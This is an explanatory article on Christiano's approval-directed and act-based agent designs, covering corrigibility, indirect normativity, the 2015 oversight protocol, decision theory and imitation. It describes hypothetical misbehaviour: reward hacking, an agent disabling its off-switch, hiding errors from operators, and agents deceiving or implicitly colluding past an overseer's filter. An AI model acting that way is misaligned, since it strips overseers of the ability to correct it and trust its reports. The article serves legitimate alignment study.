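# Approval-Directed and Act-Based Agents: AI Designs Bounded by Human Judgment

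## Why some researchers looked for an alternative to machines with goals

An approval-directed agent is a proposed AI system that takes whichever action it estimates a human overseer would rate highest after long consideration. Paul Christiano introduced the idea in 2014, when he was a doctoral student in learning theory. He later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). In the two years after 2014, he broadened the idea into a family called act-based agents, which follow what their user wants done now and have no long-term goal of their own.

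The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend. In most alignment work in the early 2010s, researchers assumed that advanced machines would pursue goals, and looked for goals that people would find acceptable. Christiano questioned this assumption and proposed agents that depend on human judgment for every choice they make. This dependence is the main argument for their safety, but it also limits them, because an overseer can miss a consequence or be tricked.

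### Goals, utilities and rewards

A goal-directed agent chooses actions for the outcomes it expects them to bring about. A navigation program that compares routes and picks the one with the earliest arrival is a humble example. The usual way to write a goal down exactly is a utility function, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number. A courier firm might score a day as parcels delivered minus ten times parcels lost. Given a utility function U, the agent works out the expected utility of each action a:

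E[U | a] = Σ P(w | a) · U(w)

Here each w is a way the world might turn out, and P(w | a) is the probability of w if the agent does a. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

The courier firm can easily state its number, but nobody knows how to state one for most things people care about. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) shows that even a silly goal is hard to specify. It uses a stock example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine built to maximize paperclips. The programmer would have to decide whether staples count, and whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, exists only in a simulated world, or has no paper left to hold. They can settle some of these questions beforehand but never all of them, and the answers matter a great deal once the machine is powerful.

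Engineers often avoid writing out the goal by using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical signal called the reward. For example, a program can learn a video game from its score, receiving one point for each enemy ship it destroys. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. In a paddle game, part of the policy might be "If the ball is to the left of the paddle, move left."

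A characteristic failure of training on reward is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of an agent that exploits a bug in the simulator where it trains. Petersen's example is a paperclip machine that gets its reward when its camera shows a big pile of clips, so it learns to stare at photographs of clips. Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) leaves reward-maximizing agents out of its analysis because such an agent may seize control of its own reward signal. It instead considers a future machine whose utility function covers states of the world, which brings back the difficulty of writing that function down.

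### Why a nearly right goal seemed dangerous

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued against relying on a very intelligent machine to notice that its goal is a bad one. He claimed that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). He also claimed that agents with very different final goals will have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals (instrumental convergence). One of these is keeping the final goal they already have. If an agent's goal is to make paperclips, for example, there will probably be more paperclips if its future self still has that goal.

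*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) models the resulting conflict as a small game. The agent can take the action that best serves its goal, or it can first disable its off-switch at a loss of c, an option the paper calls "unplug". Suppose the goal gains V if the agent keeps running and nothing if it is shut down, and the operators press the switch with probability p. Leaving the switch alone is then worth (1 − p)V and disabling it is worth V − c, so disabling it is better whenever pV is greater than c. If, for illustration, V is 1,000 and c is 5, a one per cent chance of shutdown is enough to make disabling the switch the better choice.

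The agent makes that comparison in the same way whether or not the operators have a good reason to press the switch, and whether its goal is right or slightly wrong. If the goal is wrong, the operators are more likely to press the switch once they discover the error, so the agent also gains by keeping them from discovering it. Christiano concluded in his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents* that a system with a misspecified goal has a motive to conceal problems from its users and to work against them.

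In October 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, announced a report by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Stuart Armstrong that named the missing property (*New paper*, 2014). In the report, a system is "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers step in to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reason to resist being shut down or given new preferences. Christiano and others later used the word somewhat more broadly, for a disposition to keep the overseer informed and in control as well as to accept correction.

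Some researchers held that human values are fragile, in that a small error in a goal could make it useless. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's work, compared the idea in *Superintelligence 14* to a phone number with one wrong digit, though she noted that the degree of fragility is controversial. Taylor and colleagues (2016) give a more practical example of a system tasked with curing Parkinson's disease. Its operators would be happy with a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not with a plan to multiply robotic laboratories that ran fast, effective experiments and wrecked the biosphere. Naive attempts to formalize the obvious instruction, to find a cure "without doing anything drastic", tend to fail on inspection.

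Letting the machine learn its values gradually does not solve the problem either. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) pointed out that an agent partway through learning already has some values, which can give it a reason to steer what it learns next. He worked out when this happens for certain types of agent and constructed an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

Petersen argues that an ethical superintelligence is more probable than Bostrom allows. He reasons that nobody can program a complex final goal in advance, so a superintelligent machine would have to learn one by fitting its goals and beliefs into a coherent whole. He thinks this process would give the machine some basis for ethics. He presents the argument as devil's advocacy and agrees that the problem deserves attention now. All of these arguments were about machines that did not exist, and in 2014 there was little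 else to base them on. Still, the gap that MIRI identified has persisted, and *Corrigibility Transformation* reports little progress since 2015 in defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

### Describing what is good instead of listing it

If people cannot write down what they value, they might still be able to write down a way of finding it out. Bostrom calls this indirect normativity, and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he offers it as a response to the problem that we may not know what we truly want or what is in our interest. The designer specifies a procedure, and the machine works out its result. A person does something similar when they tell an executor to "do what I would have wanted if I had known all the facts." A typical criterion, given in the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, is what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

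The instruction to an executor works because the executor is human and fills in the gaps. A machine may need the procedure in exact terms, and Christiano (2012) tried to supply them in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. In *Superintelligence 21*, Grace summarizes the scheme as Bostrom's book presents it. The scheme begins with high-resolution data about a real person. It defines that person as the simplest mathematical system that would match the data, so nobody has to understand how a brain works to refer to one. It then places this virtual human in a hypothetical setting with vast computing power and the ability to copy himself, where he can reflect for as long as he needs. Whatever value function he finally reports is, by definition, the AI's utility function.

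Nobody has to run the simulation. The definition only has to pick out an answer, which the AI then estimates as well as it can. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog essay from 2023, compares it with the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which takes one line to define and is far beyond anyone's power to count. (Mathematicians can estimate that number very closely all the same, which is the sort of thing the scheme needs the AI to do with the virtual human's conclusions.)

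Christiano claimed that the scheme was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restriction. He wrote that he did not think it was adequate for controlling AI.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) is less generous, objecting that every choice in building the model is also an ethical choice, even if it doesn't look like one. For example, leaving hunger out of the virtual human would remove something that makes people less charitable and clouds their thinking, but it would also remove part of the basis for human sympathy. Someone must also choose whose brain to model and how long to let it reflect. The question of what is right then becomes partly a question of how long to run the simulation, about which people have no intuitions. The essay allows that a long enough reflection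 might settle down and make the exact duration unimportant, but it argues against staking the future on this. It also objects that if the virtual human reports a function that only approximates the right one, a powerful optimizer may still produce a world very unlike the one the right function would favour.

The worry about near misses seems the most damaging because it brings back the off-switch problem. Although the 2012 scheme defines the goal indirectly, it still produces a machine that maximizes a utility function over the whole future. If the definition contains a mistake, the machine has the usual reasons to stop people from correcting it. A machine might also become capable enough to gain power while still unable to work out anything useful about the remote calculation that defines its goal.

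### From the whole future to the next action

Approval-direction keeps the foundation of the 2012 scheme, which is that human judgment on reflection decides what is good. But the overseer rates the machine's next action instead of evaluating outcomes directly, which is a much smaller job. In *Approval directed agents* Christiano argued that evaluating outcomes directly requires an extremely intelligent overseer who could, at least in principle, assess the entire future of the universe. He thought this was "impractical overkill" for the machines people were likely to build soon, since most of them would have no reason to think about that future.

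A smaller question may also need less reflection. Christiano called the prolonged reflection in his earlier scheme "truly outlandish", and he retreated from the scheme partly because so much thought might change the thinker's values. A person's answer after a few hours of thought under ordinary conditions is far closer to real life and far easier to predict.

In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano compares U(w), a function that scores worlds, with U′(a), a function that scores actions. An agent that maximizes expected U needs a theory of how its actions lead to worlds, and the designer has to get that theory right. Using U′ shifts much of this burden to the human scoring the actions, who can take their likely consequences into account in whatever way seems sensible. Christiano wrote that maximizing expected U might turn out to be a very useful principle for organizing a system, and that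 in that case it was unclear whether U′ would be a satisfactory replacement.

Christiano also preferred the smaller question because he wanted to avoid locking in decisions too early. A designer who fixes a goal at the start may also fix a way of making decisions, a set of starting probabilities and an attitude to infinite quantities, and a mistake in any of them may be hard to undo. An approval-directed agent can change its own reasoning, and even its overseer, whenever the current overseer would approve of the change. Christiano planned to begin with simple agents and simple overseers and improve both in parallel. He expected this process to reach the outcome that indirect normativity was meant to reach, provided that the early overseers approve of handing over to better ones and can recognize a real improvement. That is a lot to require, because a limited judge must pick out a less limited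 one, and *Approval directed agents* gives no proof that people can do this reliably.

### The sequence of proposals

Christiano published the formalization on his blog, Ordinary Ideas, on 21 April 2012. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the essay *Approval directed agents* both appeared in 2014, and MIRI released its corrigibility report on 18 October of that year. By early February 2015, Grace was quoting the essay at length to her reading group as "another view", and her list of research ideas included an analysis of Christiano's "newer proposal to avoid learning values".

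Later in 2015, Christiano proposed a concrete protocol for approval-directed agents that assumes a powerful reinforcement-learning algorithm is available. In 2015 and 2016 he also worked on act-based agents and on ALBA, a bootstrapping scheme in which trained agents help to oversee more capable successors. Iterated amplification, in which copies of the assistant being trained help a human overseer, followed in 2018, when he was at OpenAI. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to this later work, still refers readers to the posts on approval-directed and act-based agents.

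## How an approval-directed agent chooses its actions

Christiano explains the design through two characters, a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it chooses the action a that maximizes

E[R(a)]

where R(a) is the rating Hugh would give a after long consideration. Arthur cannot know this rating for certain, so it averages over the ratings it considers possible, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

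Suppose Arthur handles Hugh's mail, and an invitation arrives to speak at a conference. Arthur thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Hugh would rate accepting at 0.9, and a 30 per cent chance that he would rate it at only 0.2 because he wants to travel less. Accepting then has an expected rating of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If Arthur is confident that Hugh would rate "ask me first" at 0.8, it asks. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

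Hugh doesn't have to give most of these ratings, because Arthur predicts them. In *Approval directed agents*, Hugh's part in the rating process is hypothetical, so he can oversee many agents at once while he relaxes on the beach. The predicted rating can also reflect far more thought than the decision would normally get. Hugh might spend thirty seconds on the invitation if he answered it himself, but Arthur can try to predict what Hugh would say after thinking about it for an afternoon.

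### Good moves and moves that look good to Hugh

Unlike a goal-directed agent, Arthur needs no utility function U to score outcomes. An action's consequences still matter, but only because Hugh would consider them when rating it.

Christiano uses chess to show the difference. A goal-directed program plays the moves that give it the best chance of winning, while Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think best after studying the position for a long time. These are usually the same moves, but suppose a queen sacrifice forces a win in twenty moves and Hugh would never see why. The goal-directed program would sacrifice the queen, but Arthur would keep it, even if Arthur had found the win, unless it could show Hugh why the sacrifice works. Arthur's moves earn the highest possible expected rating from Hugh, but it may still play worse chess than the goal-directed program because Hugh's ability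 limits how well it can play.

A goal-directed agent weighs an off-switch against its goal, whereas Arthur compares the ratings that Hugh would give to "shut down" and "disable the switch". In *Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up to the 2014 essay, Christiano considers an agent that has strict instructions to turn off but calculates that it could serve its users better by carrying on. The agent shuts down if the user would rate that more highly. The user might make an exception in an extreme case where the agent has very good information, but the user decides what counts as such a case. The agent behaves cautiously because a human would want it to, and Christiano admits that this leaves open how a reasoner could recognize that its own reasoning might be flawed.

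The rule assigns a number to each action now available to Arthur and picks the action with the largest. It does not require Arthur to bring about a future in which Hugh gives high ratings, so high ratings are not Arthur's goal in that sense. The rule alone does not settle whether a machine that is good at predicting those numbers would end up pursuing goals internally.

### Three ways to define approval

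To use the rule, a programmer would have to define "the rating Hugh would give" in terms a machine can work with. Christiano, who did not claim to know what a sophisticated AI would look like, imagined a black box that did the difficult reasoning. He then asked how he would define approval for boxes that were more or less easy to work with.

The easiest case is a box that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The programmer writes a question asking how good Hugh would rate action a, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide. The program asks this question about every available action and takes the one with the highest expected rating. To get a more capable overseer, the programmer only has to edit the question, for example by replacing "Hugh" with "Hugh and a team of engineers" and "a few hours" with "a week".

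At the other extreme, the box can handle only perfectly precise statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x". Christiano calls this a "math intuition module". The programmer can't refer to Hugh directly, because Hugh is not a mathematical object, so Christiano relies on formal definitions of reflection like the one in his 2012 scheme. An algorithm could take a description of an action as input and return the rating that a virtual Hugh settles on, and the box would estimate that rating.

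It is not obvious that a machine could usefully estimate what the virtual person would say. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2012 scheme, one participant hoped that an AI as smart as people could do it, because people can already make sensible guesses, such as that the person would be against torture. Another participant suggested replacing the data that define this person with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse. The definition would then begin with a brute-force search for the data that match the code. It would pick out exactly the same person, but an AI that could not break the code would be unable to tell from the definition alone that this person objects to torture.

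That objection was about a virtual person who defines a utility function, but it applies equally to one who rates actions. Even a precise and correct definition gives the machine no guidance unless the machine can connect it with other evidence about people. Christiano himself was hesitant about the formal definitions, though he found it promising that they made any progress in such an extreme case. He expected real machines to share some of our concepts but not all.

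Christiano thought a third kind of box would be harder still. It is a function learner, which sees labelled examples of the form f(x) = y and predicts the value of f for a new x. The programmer has no way to describe approval to it, so the examples have to do all the work. Christiano sketched the following loop:

1. At time T, Arthur has a probabilistic model of what its sensors observe at each time and what rating each action would receive at each time.
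2. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating at time T.
3. The clock moves on to T + 1, and Arthur records a new observation.
4. If he wishes, Hugh enters a rating for any action at any time, including an action that Arthur did not take.
5. Arthur updates its model and the loop begins again.

If Arthur is clever enough, it eventually learns that the rating for time T means whatever Hugh will later type in. Hugh will never rate most actions, so Arthur has to predict what he would enter if he did. Christiano expected that Arthur would not try to manipulate these entries, since it only predicts them. But what Hugh does later depends partly on what Arthur does now, so Arthur's predictions about Hugh depend on its predictions about itself. Christiano called the idea promising but would not have wanted to use it in a high-stakes situation. As one improvement, he suggested giving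 Arthur other facts about approval along with the examples, which would place the method between pure learning and an explicit definition.

*Recent AI safety work*, a short research update, puts the corresponding abilities in the same order of difficulty: answering questions in natural language, answering precise questions, and predicting sequences. Christiano added that reinforcement learners might even be usable, though with different techniques. He soon came to favour supervised learning, which is training on labelled examples, despite its place in the ranking. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he says he prefers it because people can actually do the rating, with help from AI systems, and use the results as training data. This made it possible for engineers to build what had been a very speculative idea.

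The drawback is that a real person then has to do the reflecting and supply the ratings for the training set. A formal definition can give the virtual Hugh a thousand years to think, because nobody has to wait for him. For the real person, Christiano had in mind relatively short interactions with AI systems, lasting perhaps a week. He called it a big open question whether this would leave the person well enough informed to judge the AI's decisions.

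### How Hugh should use the scale

Even a perfectly honest and well-informed Hugh can lead Arthur into a bad decision by using the scale carelessly. The simplest method is to rate the best action 1 and every other action 0. This works if Arthur can predict Hugh's ratings exactly, since Arthur then does what Hugh would have told it to do, but it can lead to bad decisions when Arthur is unsure what Hugh will say.

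Christiano's example is a bridge that may collapse. Arthur can drive across it or take a slightly longer road. Arthur thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Under the simple method, crossing gets a 1 if the bridge is sound, and the detour gets a 1 if it isn't. Crossing therefore has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. It would cross at any risk of collapse below 50 per cent, because the expected ratings reflect how likely each action is to be the best one, but not how bad a mistake would be.

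Christiano offers two remedies. Hugh's ratings could reflect the utilities of the possible outcomes, with a very bad rating for crossing a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for being too cautious. Alternatively, Hugh could rate actions by how good they were given what Arthur knew at the time. The table shows all three methods, using illustrative utilities of 1, 0.999 and 0.

| How Hugh rates | Action | If the bridge is sound (99%) | If it would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
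|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action 1, others 0 | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| By utility | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Detour | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Best action as judged beforehand | Cross | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Detour | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When Hugh rates by utility, Arthur takes the detour because its expected rating is 0.999, compared with 0.99 for crossing. Since the penalty for caution is 0.001, Arthur would cross only if the risk of collapse were below one in a thousand. If Hugh instead rates actions by whether they were the best choice as judged beforehand, Arthur still takes the detour, but for a different reason. Hugh gives crossing a 0 even when he knows the bridge is sound, because Arthur didn't know that and should not have taken the risk. Crossing would earn a high rating only if Arthur knew it was safe.

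To rate by utility, Hugh has to say how much worse a collapse is than a few lost minutes. This brings back some of the problem of writing down a utility function, but the problem is much smaller because his numbers only have to cover the outcomes of one decision. To judge an action beforehand, he needs to know what Arthur believed and which possibilities it was considering. Christiano thought that Hugh should probably use both remedies, and noted that both are easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and why.

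He also wanted Hugh's ratings to make the whole system more robust. When the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes give the best rating to Arthur consulting him, even if Arthur correctly predicts what Hugh wants. Asking seems wasteful in those cases, but Arthur can't distinguish them from cases where it is confident and wrong. If it has learned to ask even when it is right, it will also ask when it is mistaken.

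In the bridge example Hugh knows more than Arthur, but according to *Abstract approval-direction* he needs to know only everything the AI knows. Suppose an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. People could find out which one with enough investigation, but they only have to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano makes the same point from the agent's side. If people would like an action because of some remote consequence, that affects the AI's choice only if the AI can predict that they would like it.

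A standard result in probability, the law of total expectation, explains why extra knowledge on Hugh's part does no harm if he rates in the right way. It can be written as

E[ E[X | more evidence] | less evidence ] = E[X | less evidence]

In words, your best guess of a better-informed person's estimate is your own estimate. If you expected theirs to be higher, you should already have raised yours. So if Hugh rates each box by the probability that it holds the diamond, Arthur's prediction of his rating equals Arthur's own probability, and Arthur chooses as well as its evidence allows. The same holds on the bridge when Hugh rates by utility, since the expected rating of 0.99 for crossing is also Arthur's own expected utility. The law does not help with the 1-or-0 method because those ratings only show which action came first and aren't estimates of how good each action is.

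### The 2015 protocol

Christiano's 2015 post *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the rule into a procedure someone could program. In this version, Hugh is a human operator who reviews a small random sample of proposed actions.

The protocol uses two independent reinforcement learners, A and B, with scores between −1 and 1. A proposes actions, and B decides whether to object to them. Each time the system needs to act, it follows these steps:

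1. The system asks A for an action. With 99 per cent probability it takes that action and moves on.
2. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, it asks B whether to challenge the action. If B does not, the system takes the action and B receives 0.
3. If B does challenge, the system notifies the operator and asks her to score both the proposal and the challenge.
4. The operator may start up further approval-directed agents to help her find and weigh possible faults in the proposal. These agents skip the 99 per cent shortcut, so B has a chance to challenge everything they do.
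5. The operator gives A a payoff of 1 or −1 according to whether the proposal seems good, and gives B a payoff of 1 or −1 according to whether the challenge was appropriate.
6. The system does not carry out the challenged action. It goes back to the first step and asks A for a new one.

The operator therefore sees very few actions. Out of 100,000 proposals, about 1,000 reach B, and if B challenged one in twenty of those, 50 would reach the operator. B should challenge an action whenever it thinks she is more likely than not to agree, because a challenge she upholds with probability p earns p − (1 − p) on average, while staying silent earns 0.

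Fifty scored proposals can guide the other 99,950 because neither learner can predict which outputs will be scored. Unscored cases do not enter the labelled training data, so both learners in effect choose as if their outputs will be scored. This is how the protocol implements the "would" in "the rating Hugh would give". Although the operator usually does not look at a proposal, A chooses the one it predicts would do best if she did.

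The arrangement depends heavily on B, because A receives a score only after a challenge and so is not penalized for a bad proposal that B fails to recognize. In the formal steps B only raises an objection, but Christiano also expected it to argue its case, and he mentions that B could offer a rebuttal if A tried to deceive the operator.

The protocol also gives A and B a description of the current state, including the system's information about the world. A can choose to discard part of the history or record something that might be useful later, and the operator can score these choices like any others. Christiano called maintaining this state a subtle part of the proposal and left the details for another post.

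He set a demanding standard for success. If engineers can automate a task at cost c, an approval-directed agent should be able to do it for not much more than c, in a way that fits the operator's preferences. For example, if engineers could train an AI that would design a rocket when this was the best way to get more paperclips, they should be able to get a rocket design from an approval-directed agent without side effects the operator would be unhappy with.

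To meet the standard, AI systems would have to be nearly as good at explaining their proposed actions as at choosing them. Christiano gives the example of a learner that flies a drone. Engineers can train it on how well it flies, but it would be much harder to build one that could explain why a particular motor command was right at a particular moment. Explanations matter less when the operator can let the system try the task and look at the result, but they become essential when she can't tell whether it succeeded, when the task takes years, or when the attempt would give the system a chance to interfere with her judgment.

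The operator must also be able to judge those explanations as if she were as smart as the agents helping her, and proposals must not be able to corrupt the evaluation itself. To guard against such corruption, Christiano originally had the output of A and B pass through a filtering algorithm, C, slightly less intelligent than they were, whenever the operator consulted them. He dropped C because A and B might implicitly communicate with it, in which case no one could infer from its limited intelligence what could get through. B or another approval-directed agent might as well do the filtering. He remarked that the failure of C "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come".

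Christiano emphasized that someone could already write code for the protocol, which he considered unusual among proposals meant to keep working as AI improves. He also said that it would perform worse than the best existing methods in most domains, and that a version that really worked might have nothing in common with this one.

### Whose decision theory the agent follows

Approval-direction was attractive partly because designers could leave some old disputes about rational choice to the overseer. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) examined when this works.

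The dispute is easiest to see in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcome one would expect on learning that the agent had taken it. An agent that takes only the closed box can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while one that takes both can expect 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so the theory recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way, so this theory recommends taking both.

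People rarely meet a reliable predictor. Oesterheld points out that such problems are easier to create with software, because programs can be copied. An agent deciding whether to cooperate with an exact copy of itself is in a similar position, since its choice is strong evidence of the copy's choice but doesn't cause it.

In Oesterheld's model, the overseer rewards the agent after it acts, and the reward is her estimate of how much utility the action achieved. Two decision theories are then at work. The overseer uses one to estimate utility, and the agent uses one to choose the action that it expects to bring the highest reward. Let H be the history of the world, a the action, o what the overseer observes of the world, and e any extra information she has. Her reward is either

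r = E[U(H) | e, a, o] or r = E[U(H) | e, do(a), o]

An approval-directed agent maximizes either E[R | a] or E[R | do(a)], where R is the reward. The first formula is evidential and the second is causal. The notation do(a) means that someone sets the action to a from outside, so the action gives no information about its own causes.

An overseer who accepts causal decision theory may have to choose between rewarding the agent accurately and rewarding the decision she thinks is right. She agrees that, once the agent has acted, the evidential formula gives the most accurate estimate of how much it has won. But if she sets rewards by that formula, she may train the agent to take one box, which she considers a mistake.

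Which decision theory prevails depends on what the overseer observes. Suppose first that she sees how much money the agent made. Knowing the action then adds nothing to her estimate, so her two formulas give the same number. The agent is in effect trying to make the most money, and it follows its own theory. An evidential agent takes one box, while a causal agent takes both because together they hold $1,000 more, whatever the predictor did.

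Suppose that someone covertly invests the winnings for the benefit of whatever the system values, so that the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. If she uses evidential decision theory, she gives a reward of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Even a causal agent then takes one box, because doing so causes her to give the larger reward. If she uses causal decision theory and thinks the closed box is as likely to be full as empty, she gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, so even an evidential agent takes both. The agent's two formulas give the same number here because the action is connected to the reward only through the overseer seeing it.

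| What the overseer sees | Causal agent, evidential overseer | Evidential agent, causal overseer | Theory that governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | The agent's |
| Only the action | Takes one box | Takes both boxes | The overseer's |

Oesterheld proves these results for every combination of the two theories, using the law of total expectation to account for the overseer knowing more than the agent. The proofs cover single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and they assume that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. They also treat only the two extremes, whereas a real overseer might learn from both the action and its results. Oesterheld left open which decision theory existing reinforcement learners follow. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, later studied how value-based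 reinforcement learners behave in such problems.

Christiano's plan to leave decision theory to the overseer can therefore work if she judges the action without waiting to see how it turns out. According to Oesterheld, Christiano considered this crucial to his conception. The 2015 protocol meets this condition for the proposals it scores, because the operator reviews a description of an action that the system has not carried out. The 2014 learning loop doesn't guarantee it. Hugh can enter a rating for an earlier time after seeing what happened, and if he rates by results, Arthur's own decision theory can determine Arthur's choices again. Oesterheld advises designers who want the overseer's theory to govern the agent's choices to have her assign rewards before she makes new observations. Her rewards will then be less accurate, and the agent may learn more slowly.

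## The wider family of act-based agents and why their errors were expected to be mild

An overseer's rating is one way to connect an agent's next action with a person's judgment. The agent could instead copy what the person would do, or infer what they are trying to get done this week and help with it. In *Act based agents*, Christiano grouped these designs under a name he credited to Yudkowsky, because they all serve what the user wants in the short term. He also thought they shared a safety advantage, since if an agent's picture of its user is roughly right, the user should be able to notice and correct its mistakes.

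### One task, three designs

The designs differ in what they predict about the user:

- An approval-directed agent takes the action the user would rate highest.
- An imitation learner takes the action the user would take in its place or, in another version, would tell it to take.
- A narrow value learner works out the user's immediate aims and takes the action that serves them best.

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano's example of an immediate aim is scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Suppose Hugh wants to meet two colleagues on Tuesday, and Arthur can see everybody's calendar. On his own, Hugh would suggest two o'clock because he is free then, but he has forgotten that one colleague collects her children at half past two. Everyone is free at eleven, but Hugh's manager has booked the only suitable room.

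As an imitator, Arthur suggests two o'clock because it correctly predicts what Hugh would do, including his oversight. As an approval-directed agent, Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each option after thinking it over with the calendars in front of him. Hugh would see the clash and give two o'clock a low rating. He would like eleven, but he would want to decide for himself whether to bother his manager, so Arthur asks him first.

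As a narrow value learner, Arthur has inferred that Hugh wants a meeting on Tuesday and cares about his colleagues' convenience. Eleven o'clock serves both aims, so Arthur writes to Hugh's manager to ask for the room. If Arthur has not yet learned that Hugh hates asking his manager for favours, this request is a mistake that the other two designs avoid.

| Design | What Arthur predicts | What Arthur does | Where it can go wrong |
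|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-direction | Hugh's rating after long thought | Asks Hugh about eleven o'clock | Hugh misjudges an option |
| Imitation | Hugh's own behaviour | Suggests two o'clock | Arthur repeats Hugh's errors, or cannot do what he does |
| Narrow value learning | Hugh's immediate aims | Asks the manager for the room | Arthur misses one of the aims |

These differences shrink as the predictions improve. A narrow value learner that knew all of Hugh's immediate preferences, including his wish to be asked first, would also have consulted him. But it would not act on a theory of his whole life. Christiano contrasts it with an ambitious value learner, which learns what people want over very long periods and could go on pursuing their goals after they died. An ambitious learner might conclude that Hugh would be happier in another career and decline to arrange the meeting.

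### What imitation gains and where it fails

Christiano called the imitator a "copycat" in *Against mimicry* (2015). It is appealing because it never does anything the user wouldn't do, so it won't plan to take over the world unless the user would in its place. One can understand why this is reassuring without a theory of human values.

He thought he could answer some obvious objections. It may be unclear what it means for a person to be "in the AI's situation", but Hugh can operate the machine by remote control, so that his outputs have the same format as Arthur's. Hugh may also be bad at the task, as most people would be at moving a robot's joints by hand. In that case, an AI can help him by handling the basic motions, and Arthur can learn to imitate the pair.

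The more serious problem is that a machine may be unable to match a person exactly. Christiano imagined a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5 per cent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot therefore imitates the person best by knocking the pile over every time.

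One such measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which statisticians use to compare probability distributions:

D(robot ‖ human) = Σ r(x) · log₂( r(x) / h(x) )

Here r(x) and h(x) are the probabilities that the robot and the human produce behaviour x. A robot that always fails gets log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. A robot that ever stacks successfully but slowly, which is what people want from it, gets an infinite divergence because the human never does that. The result is the same if an evaluator has to guess whether a single attempt came from the robot or the human. When each is equally likely, the evaluator is always right if the robot stacks slowly, but right only 97.5 per cent of the time if the robot always fails, because the human sometimes fails too.

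An agent that copies a person one step at a time can also begin a plan that it has no way of finishing. Suppose Hugh would settle a dispute with a supplier by cancelling the contract and then negotiating a better one. If Arthur can cancel contracts but can't negotiate, copying the first step leaves Hugh with no supplier. An approval-directed Arthur would do better, provided Hugh considers who will carry out the next step when he rates the cancellation.

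In practice, then, a copycat lacks the guarantee that made it attractive. It cannot match its target exactly, so its behaviour depends on how it approximates that target. Christiano concluded that the sensible response was to go back to maximizing something, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. But he wanted to avoid some of the dangers of maximization, so he thought it was worth trying to repair imitation.

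*Mimicry and meeting halfway* (2015) proposed having the human work in a way that the machine could copy, to deal with systems that might be able to manipulate a person without being able to imitate them. Approval seemed suited to weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation to powerful ones, which can reproduce human behaviour. But real systems would probably be strong in some ways and weak in others.

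The scheme is a game with a third player, an AI evaluator called Eva. Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva guesses which of them produced each result. Hugh must always complete the task but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur, while Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. With the blocks, Hugh slows down until he takes ten seconds. He no longer lets the pile collapse, so a collapse would identify Arthur, and Arthur does best by stacking the blocks slowly too. Christiano based the game on generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces examples and another tries to tell them from real data, but he had the source of the real data, Hugh, cooperate.

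Arthur can learn a task this way only if the task is within what Christiano calls the "intersection" of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities. The scheme fails when Eva can divide the ways of doing the task into a "Hugh" group and an "Arthur" group such that neither Hugh nor Arthur can use any method in the other's group. The intersection can be weaker than either one's abilities. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, moving is outside the intersection even though both can move.

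After training, the system carries out most of Arthur's actions without checking them. Occasionally it pauses before acting and calls Hugh, who produces his own action without seeing Arthur's. Eva then guesses which action is Arthur's. Arthur gains a point if she is wrong and loses one if she is right, so Arthur chooses every action as if it will be checked.

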